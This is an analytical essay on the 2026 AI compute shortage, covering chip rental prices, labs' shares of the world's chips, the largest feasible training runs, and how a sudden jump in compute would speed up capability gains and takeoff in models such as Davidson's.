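Rental prices are the best guide to what an extra unit of computing costs today. Old chips normally lose value as better ones appear, but in 2026 rents rose for both old and new chips. In June, traders on the prediction market Kalshi doubted that the rent for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, would return to its May peak (TechNews, *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高*, 2026). By September it had passed that peak (정, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, 2026). Companies that couldn't get enough of the newest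 chips were turning to the H100, released in 2022, and its rent rose 22 percent in a month.

By October the evidence was less clear because measures of H100 rental prices had diverged. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of actual transactions with the median price in 36 advertisements.

| Date in 2026 | Chip | Rent per hour | Measure | Reported by |
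|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | B200 | about $4.40 | Silicon Data index | CNAS |
| March 16 | B200 | $5.04 | Silicon Data index | CNAS |
| May 30 | B200 | $6.11 | Ornn trading platform | TechNews |
| September 7 | B200 | $6.75 | Ornn trading platform | 정 |
| Early August | H100 | $2.69 | Ornn trading platform | 정 |
| September 7 | H100 | $3.28 | Ornn trading platform | 정 |
| Mid-October | H100 | $2.74 | Transaction index | EconoTimes |
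| October 12–18 | H100 | $3.53 | Median advertised price | EconoTimes |

The two October prices for the H100 differ by 29 percent, which is more than the price rose in the month to September. The drop from $3.28 to $2.74 may therefore be a real fall or just a change of measure. Within a single measure, the B200's price rose about 15 percent between January and mid-March and another 10 percent between the end of May and September, which is good evidence that chips were scarce over those months.

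The scarcity wasn't uniform, though. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply", with sellers unable to find customers for their machines. Unrented servers are a literal hardware overhang. But the H100's rent can move by a fifth in a month, so machines that sit idle one month may all be rented the next. Hourly rents also vary more than large developers' costs, because these companies get much of their computing on multi-year contracts.

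### Has demand used up the slack?

In spring 2026 two essays argued that AI was moving from a surplus of computing to a shortage. Steve Newman's *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026) describes the slack before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and factories could switch fairly easily to chips designed for AI. The overhang Newman describes was mainly in manufacturing capacity, because the AI chips didn't exist yet but the industry could produce them quickly once somebody was willing to pay.

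Both the sixfold growth of 2023 and the slower growth since fit this account. Newman's claim that computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022 is probably too high. He also says that capacity doubles every seven months, which gives less than 200-fold growth over the same period. The larger figure could come from counting only the chips sold since 2022, which would make the starting stock look tiny.

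Newman thinks AI is running out of chip-making capacity to take from other industries. He cites a forecast that AI will use most of the world's memory production in 2026 and 69 percent of it in 2027. The argument is convincing for memory but weaker for logic dies, because seven-eighths of advanced logic dies still went to other uses in 2025, though TSMC may be unable or unwilling to reassign that capacity quickly.

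Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates both supply and demand in tokens. The supply estimate assumes that all of Nvidia's newest Blackwell systems, which make up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power, are running a single large open model, Kimi K2.6. The speed of reading a prompt depends mainly on how fast the chips can do arithmetic, and the speed of writing the answer depends mainly on how fast they can move data out of memory. Epoch AI calculated the time for each stage and corrected the results against 111 real tests. The systems could produce 20 billion output tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input, 6 billion at 25,000 and only 500 million at 128,000. This is part of the reason AI agents, which work with very long inputs, use up capacity so quickly.

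Demand is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI took the heavy use of AI at Meta and Apple, where some engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens, and supposed that every software developer who uses AI daily did the same. That would require between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The number of tokens that Google processes has been growing about tenfold a year, as has the total for all providers, while Epoch AI expected supply to grow only 3.4-fold. If both trends continue, demand overtakes supply after

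years = log(supply / demand) / log(10 / 3.4)

By this estimate, demand will exceed supply in five months to three years for requests with 25,000 tokens of input. For the longest requests, demand either exceeds supply already or will do so within about ten months. The later finding that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year pushes these dates back somewhat.

The range is wide, and the tenfold growth rate is the weakest part of the estimate. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the growth comes from small, cheap models, and providers have cut many of their prices, which encourages use. Epoch AI acknowledges both problems. Its calculation shows that a crunch was plausible in 2026, but the rents and rationing are better evidence that one had begun.

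AI companies visibly rationed computing that spring. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, Anthropic made subscribers' allowances run out faster at peak hours and blocked some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began shutting down Sora, its video generator, while use of its coding assistant surged. Companies with spare computing would have had little reason to turn away paying customers.

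Suppliers' statements about their backlogs also suggest a shortage, but they deserve less weight. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what the company could produce. Customers have booked its most advanced line through 2028, along with all the capacity of a planned Arizona factory that TSMC hasn't started building. In April 2026 Wei said that supply wouldn't catch up until 2027, and the head of SK Hynix has said the memory shortage could last until 2030. But suppliers benefit when customers expect a shortage, and anxious customers order more than they need. After the pandemic, chipmakers expanded to meet duplicate orders and lost money. Wei has admitted to being "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real. TSMC's decision to delay maintenance is stronger evidence of a shortage, because it has a real cost.

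In *Ways to think about token pricing*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans accepts that there was a crunch in early 2026 but considers it temporary. He attributes it to the sudden success of one product, AI for software development, and points to a trillion dollars or more of data-center investment on the way. He may be right about the price of running today's models. For training runs, though, even a two-year shortage is long, because developers would normally make their largest run about 25 times larger in that time.

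### How long can one developer outgrow the world?

A developer's computing capacity can grow faster than the world's supply as long as someone else's grows more slowly. By May 2026, Anthropic had agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of the Colossus 1 data center, which had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic probably had a little over a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so Colossus 1 alone could have increased its computing capacity by more than a quarter without adding to the world's supply of chips.

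This can't go on forever, and the limit is easy to calculate:

share after t years = starting share × (developer's growth / world growth)^t

years to reach a given share = log(given share / starting share) / log(developer's growth / world growth)

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. To illustrate the limit on their growth, it assumed they started with 20 percent. If their capacity grew fourfold a year while the world's grew threefold, their share would reach about 80 percent within five years. If the world's capacity grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would reach that share in three years.

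| Growth of the two companies | Growth of the world | Years from 20% to 40% | Years from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 4× | 2.5× | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 3× | 2.5× | 3.8 | 7.6 |

The companies would run into difficulty before their share of the world's computing reached 100 percent, because most of their growth has to come from new chips. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing and the two companies have 20. To quadruple in a year, they need 60 more, while the world adds 150, so they must get 40 percent of the new chips. They need 64 percent the next year and 102 percent in the third. Fourfold growth can therefore last about two years before the companies also have to take over existing machines from other users.

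Competition shortens this period. The five developers with the most computing power, which include Google and Meta, together had a little under half of the world's total at the end of 2025. If their combined share was 45 percent and all five tried to grow fourfold each year while the world's total grew 2.5-fold, they would need 90 percent of new chips in the first year and far more new chips than would be made in the second. Some would have to grow more slowly, and the price of computing power would help determine which.

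Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's computing, their own computing grows only as fast as the total. A developer whose computing grows fourfold a year has ten times as much after 1.7 years, but at 2.5-fold growth this takes 2.5 years. Until then, it can enlarge a training run faster only by taking chips away from its customers and its other research.

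## How much larger a training run could be launched with the chips that exist?

The largest training run with a public estimate is still the one for Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI released the model in July 2025, and data centers have grown a great deal since then. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1,475,000 H100s, Epoch AI estimates. If every chip there spent 100 days on one model at 40 percent utilisation, the run would use

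1,475,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 5.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP

or ten times as much as Grok 4. The same calculation gives an upper limit for other groups of chips:

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Training compute in 100 days | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Abilene site, November 2026 | 1.02 million | 3.5 × 10²⁷ | 7 |
| Colossus 2, late 2026 | 1.48 million | 5.1 × 10²⁷ | 10 |
| All of OpenAI's chips, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 6.0 × 10²⁷ | 12 |
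| Google's working chips, end of 2025 | about 4 million | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 28 |
| All of OpenAI's chips, end of 2026, if they quadruple again | 7 million | 2.4 × 10²⁸ | 48 |
| The world's working chips, end of 2025 | about 16 million | 5.5 × 10²⁸ | 110 |
| All chips sold by the end of 2026, if additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year | 53 million | 1.8 × 10²⁹ | 370 |

These figures assume training with 16-bit numbers. An H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which major labs now widely use for training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. An 8-bit run could therefore be up to twice as large, though the gain in practice is probably smaller. The chip counts are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives an 80 percent chance that its estimate of a site's power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The estimate for Colossus 2 is one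 of the more reliable ones because the owner disclosed which chips it installed and how many.

A bigger problem is that Grok 4 is an old baseline, and developers have disclosed little about their more recent runs. If the largest training run had kept growing fivefold a year after July 2025, it would have reached about 4.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, almost exactly the amount Colossus 2 could do in 100 days. So the tenfold gap between Grok 4 and Colossus 2 may be an overhang, or may just be 17 months of ordinary growth that nobody outside the companies has seen.

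Single sites aren't growing fast enough to widen the gap. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. When it randomly varied the data to allow for errors, most of the results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. It expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Yet according to Epoch AI, the largest training run in late 2027 could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents if training runs stay on trend. Developers could make up part of the difference with longer runs, since a nine-month run would use 2.7 times as much compute as a 100-day run on the same chips.

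### Who uses the world's chips

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. Of the three, only OpenAI had disclosed its total capacity, 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power. Epoch AI converted this into chips by assuming that the mix of Nvidia chips OpenAI added matched Nvidia's sales, with a delay for installation. The result was 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gave 1.64 million, so the OpenAI part of the estimate is fairly solid.

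The estimate for Anthropic is weaker because it starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI suggests that much of Anthropic's capacity may have arrived late in the year, or that its chips were cheaper, since many were designed by Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts Anthropic at 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with an interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million, and xAI at about 615,000.

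The three middle estimates add up to 3.5 million H100-equivalents. To turn this into a share, we need the number of chips operating worldwide, which is lower than the number sold because installation takes time. If the delay was three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, and the three companies had 22 percent of them. If it was six months, 12 million were operating and their share was 30 percent.

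Adding the AI labs inside Google and Meta raises the share to between 38 and 51 percent. These two labs are the hardest to measure because nobody outside the companies knows exactly how they divide their chips. Google says about half of its machine learning computing goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see.

Perhaps half of the world's working AI chips were outside the leading labs, but few were idle. They were running recommendation systems, image and video generators, smaller companies' models and other workloads. Anyone who wanted them for a training run would mostly have to negotiate with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

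### If a government pooled the chips

A government could try to get around this by making companies hand over their chips. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated that a US national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That is about 500 times the compute of the largest run as of July 2025.

They reached the figure in two ways. The first assumes that the project spends 0.8 percent of American GDP, the share that went to NASA at the peak of the Apollo programme, which comes to $244 billion a year for three years. With 80 percent of the money going on hardware and price-performance improving by 30 percent a year, the project could afford a 100-day run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at 8-bit precision. The second extends the trend in Nvidia's sales to American customers, which gives 27 million H100-equivalents and, by their calculation,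 about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. At 40 percent utilisation those chips would provide 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is closer to the headline figure.

Most of the 500-fold increase doesn't come from pooling. If training compute had kept growing fourfold a year, the largest run would have been 32 times bigger by the end of 2027. The project adds a further factor of 16, equal to two more years of growth. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would supply a factor of four or five, if the largest run got the same share of the chips as before. The rest presumably has to come from giving one run a much larger share of the chips, since the spending they assume is close to what Nvidia's customers were already on course to spend.

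Chip supply has grown faster than Berg and Ho expected. They thought the project would have 27 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. If the five hyperscalers still own 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026, the companies will have about 38 million, although some of those are outside the United States.

Getting enough electricity to one place would be harder. The 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, while Colossus 2 has 1.2 gigawatts. Large power stations have typically taken about five years to build. Berg and Ho think the government could move faster by using the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first, to claim some of the 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity already planned for 2027. That seems possible with strong political support, but the government would still have to build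 the site. Berg and Ho don't account for how the project's demand would affect chip prices. A government might start such a project only during a war over Taiwan, when Nvidia would struggle to supply the chips.

### Why a developer can use only part of its chips

To launch a larger run, a developer has to take chips away from other uses. At $2.74 per H100-hour, the actual rental price in mid-October 2026, 100 days on all of Colossus 2 would cost about $9.7 billion. Anthropic spent roughly that much on all its computing in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) owns Colossus 2, the world's largest AI site, and already shares it with Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor. It evidently finds renting out part of the site more attractive than a larger run of its own.

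In 2024 Epoch AI assumed that the best-supplied company might get a third of the power available to AI data centers and put 80 percent of that into one training run, or 26 percent of the total. OpenAI was far below this at the end of 2025, with about 11 percent of the world's working chips and roughly half of its computing used to serve customers. If it had stopped every experiment and put the other half into one run, it could have completed a run about six times as large as Grok 4's in 100 days.

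A developer with the money can rent existing chips quickly if their owner is willing. Anthropic's spending on compute reportedly rose from about $3 billion to $6 billion between the first and second quarters of 2026. Building a new cluster takes longer. xAI built the first Colossus in just over four months, but Berg and Ho note that 16 months would normally count as very impressive. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a site that also needs new power plants would take three to five years from the decision to expand.

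Stopping the experiments would also make the large run more likely to fail, because some of them are the smaller "derisking runs" that prepare for it. A lab can pay for many of these at once, but some have to wait for the results of others. Berg and Ho think this may be partly why GPT-4.5 took longer and needed much more human effort than OpenAI had expected.

Some problems, such as chip breakdowns, become serious only at large scale. Suppose each chip breaks down once every 50,000 hours, or nearly six years. A run on 16,000 chips, the number Meta used for Llama 3.1, would have a breakdown about every three hours. A run on the roughly 400,000 chips at Abilene would have one every seven or eight minutes. Since all the chips are working on the same model, one breakdown can hold up the others unless engineers have designed the system to carry on without the missing chip. They can't fully test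 such a system until they have a machine that big.

### Linking sites and finding enough data

A company's chips are also spread over many places. During training, each group of chips works out how the parameters should change, and the groups must combine their results before the next step. For a model with ten trillion parameters, at two bytes each, one set of changes is 20 terabytes. Sending it over a connection that carries one terabit per second would take 160 seconds, and the chips might spend most of their time waiting. At four petabits per second, it would take 0.04 seconds. In 2024, Epoch AI thought developers could build connections that fast between data centers, and that these connections would be enough for training runs of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

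Google probably trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers, but linking whole campuses was still uncommon in June 2026, and developers had demonstrated it only on clusters smaller than the largest. Developers can buy the cables, but the campuses also have to be in suitable places, so a company that planned its sites for this has an advantage. Mixed hardware makes a large run harder still. About half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 was probably Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and the rest was Nvidia's and Google's. A single run across all of them would need software that works on three kinds of chip and keeps the faster ones from waiting for the slower.

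A larger run also needs more data. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, a developer with ten times the compute should use about 3.5 times as much text. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the data available by 2030, including images, audio and video, would be enough for runs of at least 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is 12 times what Colossus 2 could do in 100 days, so a shortage of data probably wouldn't prevent a run at one site. It could limit a run on all the world's chips, which would need about three times as much compute as the low end of Epoch's estimate. AI-generated text might help, but producing it takes compute too.

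It's harder to estimate how much RL a developer could add at short notice. RL needs tasks that a grader can score reliably, and a model learns little from tasks it always or never solves. A developer can pay people to write more tasks, or have models write them, but someone must check that the grader rewards the right behaviour.

### How much room is left

OpenAI could avoid most of the problems of linking sites by using Abilene, where Epoch AI lists it as the only user. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, the site's estimated computing power rose from 509,000 to 1,019,000 H100-equivalents within a week in autumn 2026, partly because Epoch AI revised an older figure. If OpenAI's total has reached 7 million H100-equivalents, a run on the whole site would use about 15 percent of the company's computing power. OpenAI could keep serving its customers and continue most of its experiments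 during the run.

In 100 days, Abilene could train a model on seven times as much compute as Grok 4, or up to 14 times with 8-bit numbers. That is 0.7 to 1.4 times the size of the run the fivefold trend predicts for December 2026. If OpenAI's training runs have kept up with the trend, OpenAI has almost no room for a sudden jump at a single site. But if its final runs are still about the size of GPT-4.5's because it has used its extra chips for experiments and serving customers, its next one could be about 13 times larger, even with 16-bit numbers.

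## In theory, does a sudden scale-up bring the next capability step sooner?

A sudden increase in the size of training runs should bring the next capability step forward by about as long as ordinary growth would have taken to produce the same increase. A capability step here means a fixed gain on some stated measure of what AI can do. The simplest model assumes that every step takes the same multiple of effective compute, which grows as budgets rise, chips deliver more FLOP per dollar and algorithms improve. These three growth factors multiply, so their logarithms add:

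years per step = log(multiple needed) / (log budget growth + log price-performance growth + log algorithmic growth)

Suppose a step takes 100 times as much effective compute. Budgets and price-performance have together raised training compute about fivefold a year since 2020. If algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and the step takes

log 100 / (log 5 + log 3) ≈ 1.7 years

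If budgets stay flat while price-performance improves 1.35-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows only about fourfold a year. A capability step that needs 100 times the effective compute then takes 3.3 years. These numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows whether the next important capability needs 100 times the effective compute, ten times, or something that more compute won't provide.

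Now suppose a developer suddenly trains on ten times as much compute, and growth then continues at the old rate. Only a tenfold increase remains to be made, so the first step takes 0.85 years instead of 1.7. The jump halves the interval because ten is the square root of 100. If the step needed a thousandfold increase, the jump would shorten it from 2.55 years to 1.7, which is the same saving of about ten months. In general:

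time saved = log(size of the jump) / log(yearly growth of effective compute)

So we can estimate the time saved just from how fast effective compute would otherwise grow, without knowing how big the next step is. With flat budgets, the same tenfold jump would save about 20 months.

If chips are so scarce that a tenfold budget buys only five times the compute, the scale-up saves seven months instead of ten. Extending a 100-day run to 200 days saves no time, because it takes 100 more days and only doubles the compute, which equals 93 days of growth at the 15-fold annual rate.

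### How uncertain the inputs are

Algorithmic progress is the least certain of the three growth rates. The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers pretraining between 2012 and 2023. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists later estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for all stages of training combined. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) finds only about 1.6-fold when the amount of data and model size stay fixed.

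| Algorithmic progress per year | Years per 100× step, compute growing fivefold | Years per 100× step, flat budgets | Months saved by a tenfold jump, compute growing fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 2.2 | 6.0 | 13 |
| 3× | 1.7 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 10× | 1.2 | 1.8 | 7 |

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate, 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. But it measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls, and that compute is easier to reduce once somebody has shown what works. The interval formula requires the rate for models that go beyond existing ones.

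The assumption that equal multiples of effective compute bring equal gains has some support. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by assuming that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The best models improved in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (0.45 to 0.67), although the calculation did not use dates or compute. Effective compute was growing roughly exponentially over the same years, so capability should rise in a straight line if the assumption is right.

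At that pace, a 1.7-year step is about 0.9 units, a little less than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues also fitted a formula that converts their scale into the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human. By that formula, a gain of 0.9 units would make the tasks almost 30 times longer. The single scale leaves out a lot, since some companies' models are better at programming and others at images.

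Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* compares models with people instead. It guesses that a tenfold increase moves a model up by about 1.2 standard deviations among the members of a profession, with very large error bars, and also makes it somewhat faster and cheaper to run. Two such increases would take a model from the median professional to about the top 1 percent. Part of the evidence is that GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on several exams, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. The essay suggests that in some fields, being far better than the best human might not help much. If returns diminish like this, a tenfold jump still saves ten months of growth, but those ten months bring less benefit.

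### A one-off jump and a lasting rise

A one-off jump in spending makes every later step arrive sooner by the same amount, so the intervals between steps don't change, whereas a lasting rise in the growth rate of spending shortens every interval. The table below shows how many years from now a developer would reach each of the next three 100× steps, again with illustrative numbers.

| Training budget | First step | Second step | Third step |
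|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 3.5-fold a year | 1.7 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Jumps tenfold, then grows 3.5-fold a year | 0.9 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| Grows sevenfold a year | 1.4 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| Jumps tenfold, then stays flat until the old trend catches up | 1.6 | 3.4 | 5.1 |

The developer that raises its spending growth to sevenfold a year starts behind the one that jumps, but overtakes it after 3.3 years. By then its budget is also ten times what it would have been on the old trend. It can't sustain this growth for long, because after five years its budget would be nearly 17,000 times what it was at the start.

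In the last row, the developer only spends money early. A tenfold jump uses up 1.8 years of budget growth, and if the budget then stays flat for 1.8 years, the first step comes just six weeks early and later steps come no earlier. If the step needed only ten times the effective compute, however, the jump would supply all of it at once and save the full ten months.

A jump could have a lasting effect if better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for this feedback to keep progress accelerating without any growth in compute or staff. The index is a rescaled version of the measure from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

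They estimate the actual gain at about 9 percent per point. This is based on reports from Anthropic's engineers that Claude made them four times as productive, up from almost no benefit in early 2025, when Anthropic's models scored 16 points lower. The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true gain is probably below 9 percent, but they expect it to rise. As long as the gain stays below the threshold, a jump in compute speeds up research only temporarily, because further improvements get harder to find. Above the threshold, the head start would keep growing.

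Even then, each round of the feedback takes time. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that progress can't grow towards infinity by a fixed date unless the time per round shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every round includes a 100-day training run, there can be at most three or four rounds a year.

### Room to spend in Cotra's and Davidson's models

Forecasters have had to estimate how much developers would be willing to spend. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of advanced AI, known as Bio Anchors, combined an estimate of the compute such an AI would need with trends in algorithms, hardware and spending. Cotra expected spending on the largest run to grow only 3 percent a year once it reached about $200 billion, while price-performance and algorithmic efficiency each doubled every two and a half years. At those rates, a 100× step after that point takes about eight years,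 and almost all the progress comes from better chips and algorithms.

Tom Davidson extended this approach in *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Davidson measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. The "effective FLOP gap" is the difference in the effective compute needed to train the two. His best guess was a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, but he considered anything from one to eight orders plausible. Comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3 suggested about five orders, and comparing brain size with intelligence in humans suggested about two.

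He first estimated how fast developers would cross the gap through investment alone. The effective compute of the largest run would grow about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year (fivefold) while developers gave it a rising share of the world's AI chips. Once they couldn't raise the share any further, growth would fall to about 0.4 orders a year (2.5-fold). If the share can supply one order of magnitude, the calculation is roughly

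years of takeoff = (gap − 1) / 0.4

which gives about eight years for a gap of four orders and two or three years for a gap of two. Without any room to raise the share, the answers would be ten years and five. The extra room saves about two and a half years in both cases, so it matters much more when the gap is small.

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model adds the effects of automation. At each time step, it calculates the effective compute of the largest run and converts it into the share of tasks that AI can perform. This share determines how much AI speeds up research on chips and algorithms and how much it adds to the economy. Those effects then determine the size of the next run. With Davidson's best guesses, automation shortens takeoff from about 12 years to about five. In 10,000 simulations with randomly varied assumptions, the median takeoff was 2.9 years, and a tenth were shorter than 0.8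 years. The very short takeoffs mostly combined a small gap with plenty of room to raise the largest run's share of chips, or had AI already doing much of the research when takeoff began.

In Davidson's model, AI that is easier to develop tends to bring a faster takeoff, because it arrives while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips. Sandberg and Shulman argued in 2010 that AI arriving early would lead to a gradual takeoff. The two views are compatible because Sandberg and Shulman considered how many copies of an AI the hardware could run, while Davidson considered how much larger a training run could be.

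Davidson estimated that the largest training run's share of computing power could rise by three or four orders of magnitude, and that this room would shrink to one or two by 2030. It has probably shrunk faster, because even a 100-day run on all the AI chips working at the end of 2025 would have been only about two orders of magnitude larger than Grok 4's training run. Total spending on chips has also grown faster than he assumed. He expected it to double about every three years, but the hyperscalers' capital spending has grown about 70 percent a year. Both changes make a sudden jump less important relative to ordinary growth.

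The model doesn't explain why developers spend less than they could. It assumes that investors "wake up" when AI can readily automate about 6 percent of tasks, and that spending rises quickly after that. Davidson lists this as a limitation, along with the fact that the model omits data.

### Skipping the intermediate sizes

A jump may save less time than the formula predicts because developers learn how to do larger runs from smaller ones. Davidson's 2023 report assumes that experts have two to five years to experiment with a new quantity of compute before they design the run that uses it. So his estimates of what a given amount of compute can achieve don't apply to a developer that suddenly received that compute tomorrow.

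One example of what can go wrong is a scaling law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020, which recommended spending most of any extra compute on a bigger model and relatively little on more text. This was wrong, partly because they had fitted the law to small models, and Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it two years later. The mistake wasted more compute as runs got larger. A formula in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) implies that the old recipe needed about seven times as much compute as the new one at 10²³ FLOP, and nearly 18 times as much at 10²⁴. A developer that followed the old recipe and enlarged its run tenfold between those sizes would have got only about a fourfold improvement. At the growth rates used above, this would save six months instead of ten. It's unclear how many developers followed the recipe,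 but those that did could have found the error with a few medium-sized runs.

### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

The interval formula treats algorithmic progress as independent of compute, but Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that it isn't. They tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency that *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, replaced its components with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to Transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't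 tested still left the total below 100.

They then trained both types of network at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters for Transformers and 20 million for LSTMs. According to the fitted curves, ten times the compute lowers the part of the loss above the floor by 19 percent for a Transformer and 14 percent for an LSTM, so the Transformer saves more compute as runs get larger. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach one loss level and a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one. If the curves hold at the scale of 2023 training runs, even an early Transformer would have a 352-fold compute advantage over an LSTM.

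By this estimate, algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023 totaled about 3,360-fold, and the switch to Transformers and the correction to Kaplan's recipe account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. The total is very uncertain because it extrapolates from experiments of at most roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to a run about 60,000 times larger. Changing the difference between the two curves' slopes by 25 percent in either direction gave totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, but the Transformer switch and the Kaplan correction still accounted for most of the progress.

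If this is right, some of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from growth in compute. The fitted slopes imply that every tenfold increase in compute makes a Transformer's advantage over an LSTM about 2.4 times larger, even without any new invention. As compute grows, comparing each year's models with an LSTM would then show steady algorithmic progress, even if comparing them with the previous year's Transformers showed none. Adding the progress measured against the LSTM to the growth in compute would count part of that growth twice.

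*Algorithmic progress in language models* came to a different conclusion. It fitted formulas to published results and found that letting the slopes change over time made almost no difference. The results come from real models of many sizes, but compute and algorithms improved together over those years, so their effects are hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments can separate them and are therefore better evidence that algorithms can depend on scale, although they cover only a few of the inventions and much smaller models.

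A sudden jump in compute could be worth much more than the formula predicts if better algorithms are already waiting for it. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute) × training compute

If algorithms are good enough to make use of more compute, a tenfold jump in compute raises both terms and multiplies capability by 100, which completes a full step by itself. If compute has already caught up with the algorithms, the same jump multiplies capability only by ten. Nobody has shown that today's developers have a stock of known algorithms that larger runs would let them use.

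Researchers might find algorithms that depend on large scale after a jump in compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests that each increase in compute makes new methods worth using, and makes good ones easier to recognise because their advantage is bigger. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and test. A reader objects in a comment on the essay that researchers first developed its three largest advances at tiny scale. The objection seems strong for the Transformer, which already had an eightfold advantage over the LSTM in Gundlach and colleagues' small experiments. Researchers may need large runs to learn how valuable a method is, but not to discover it.

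Scale-dependence would also slow progress when compute stops growing. Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought calculates that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every seven months while compute was rising, but would have doubled only every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. If a developer with a flat budget progressed at the slower pace, 1.9-fold a year, a 100× step would take nearly five years instead of 3.3. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers who expected compute to stay scarce would look for different algorithms, ones that work well in small runs. Researchers at the frontier have had little reason to look for these, so past progress may understate how many there are.

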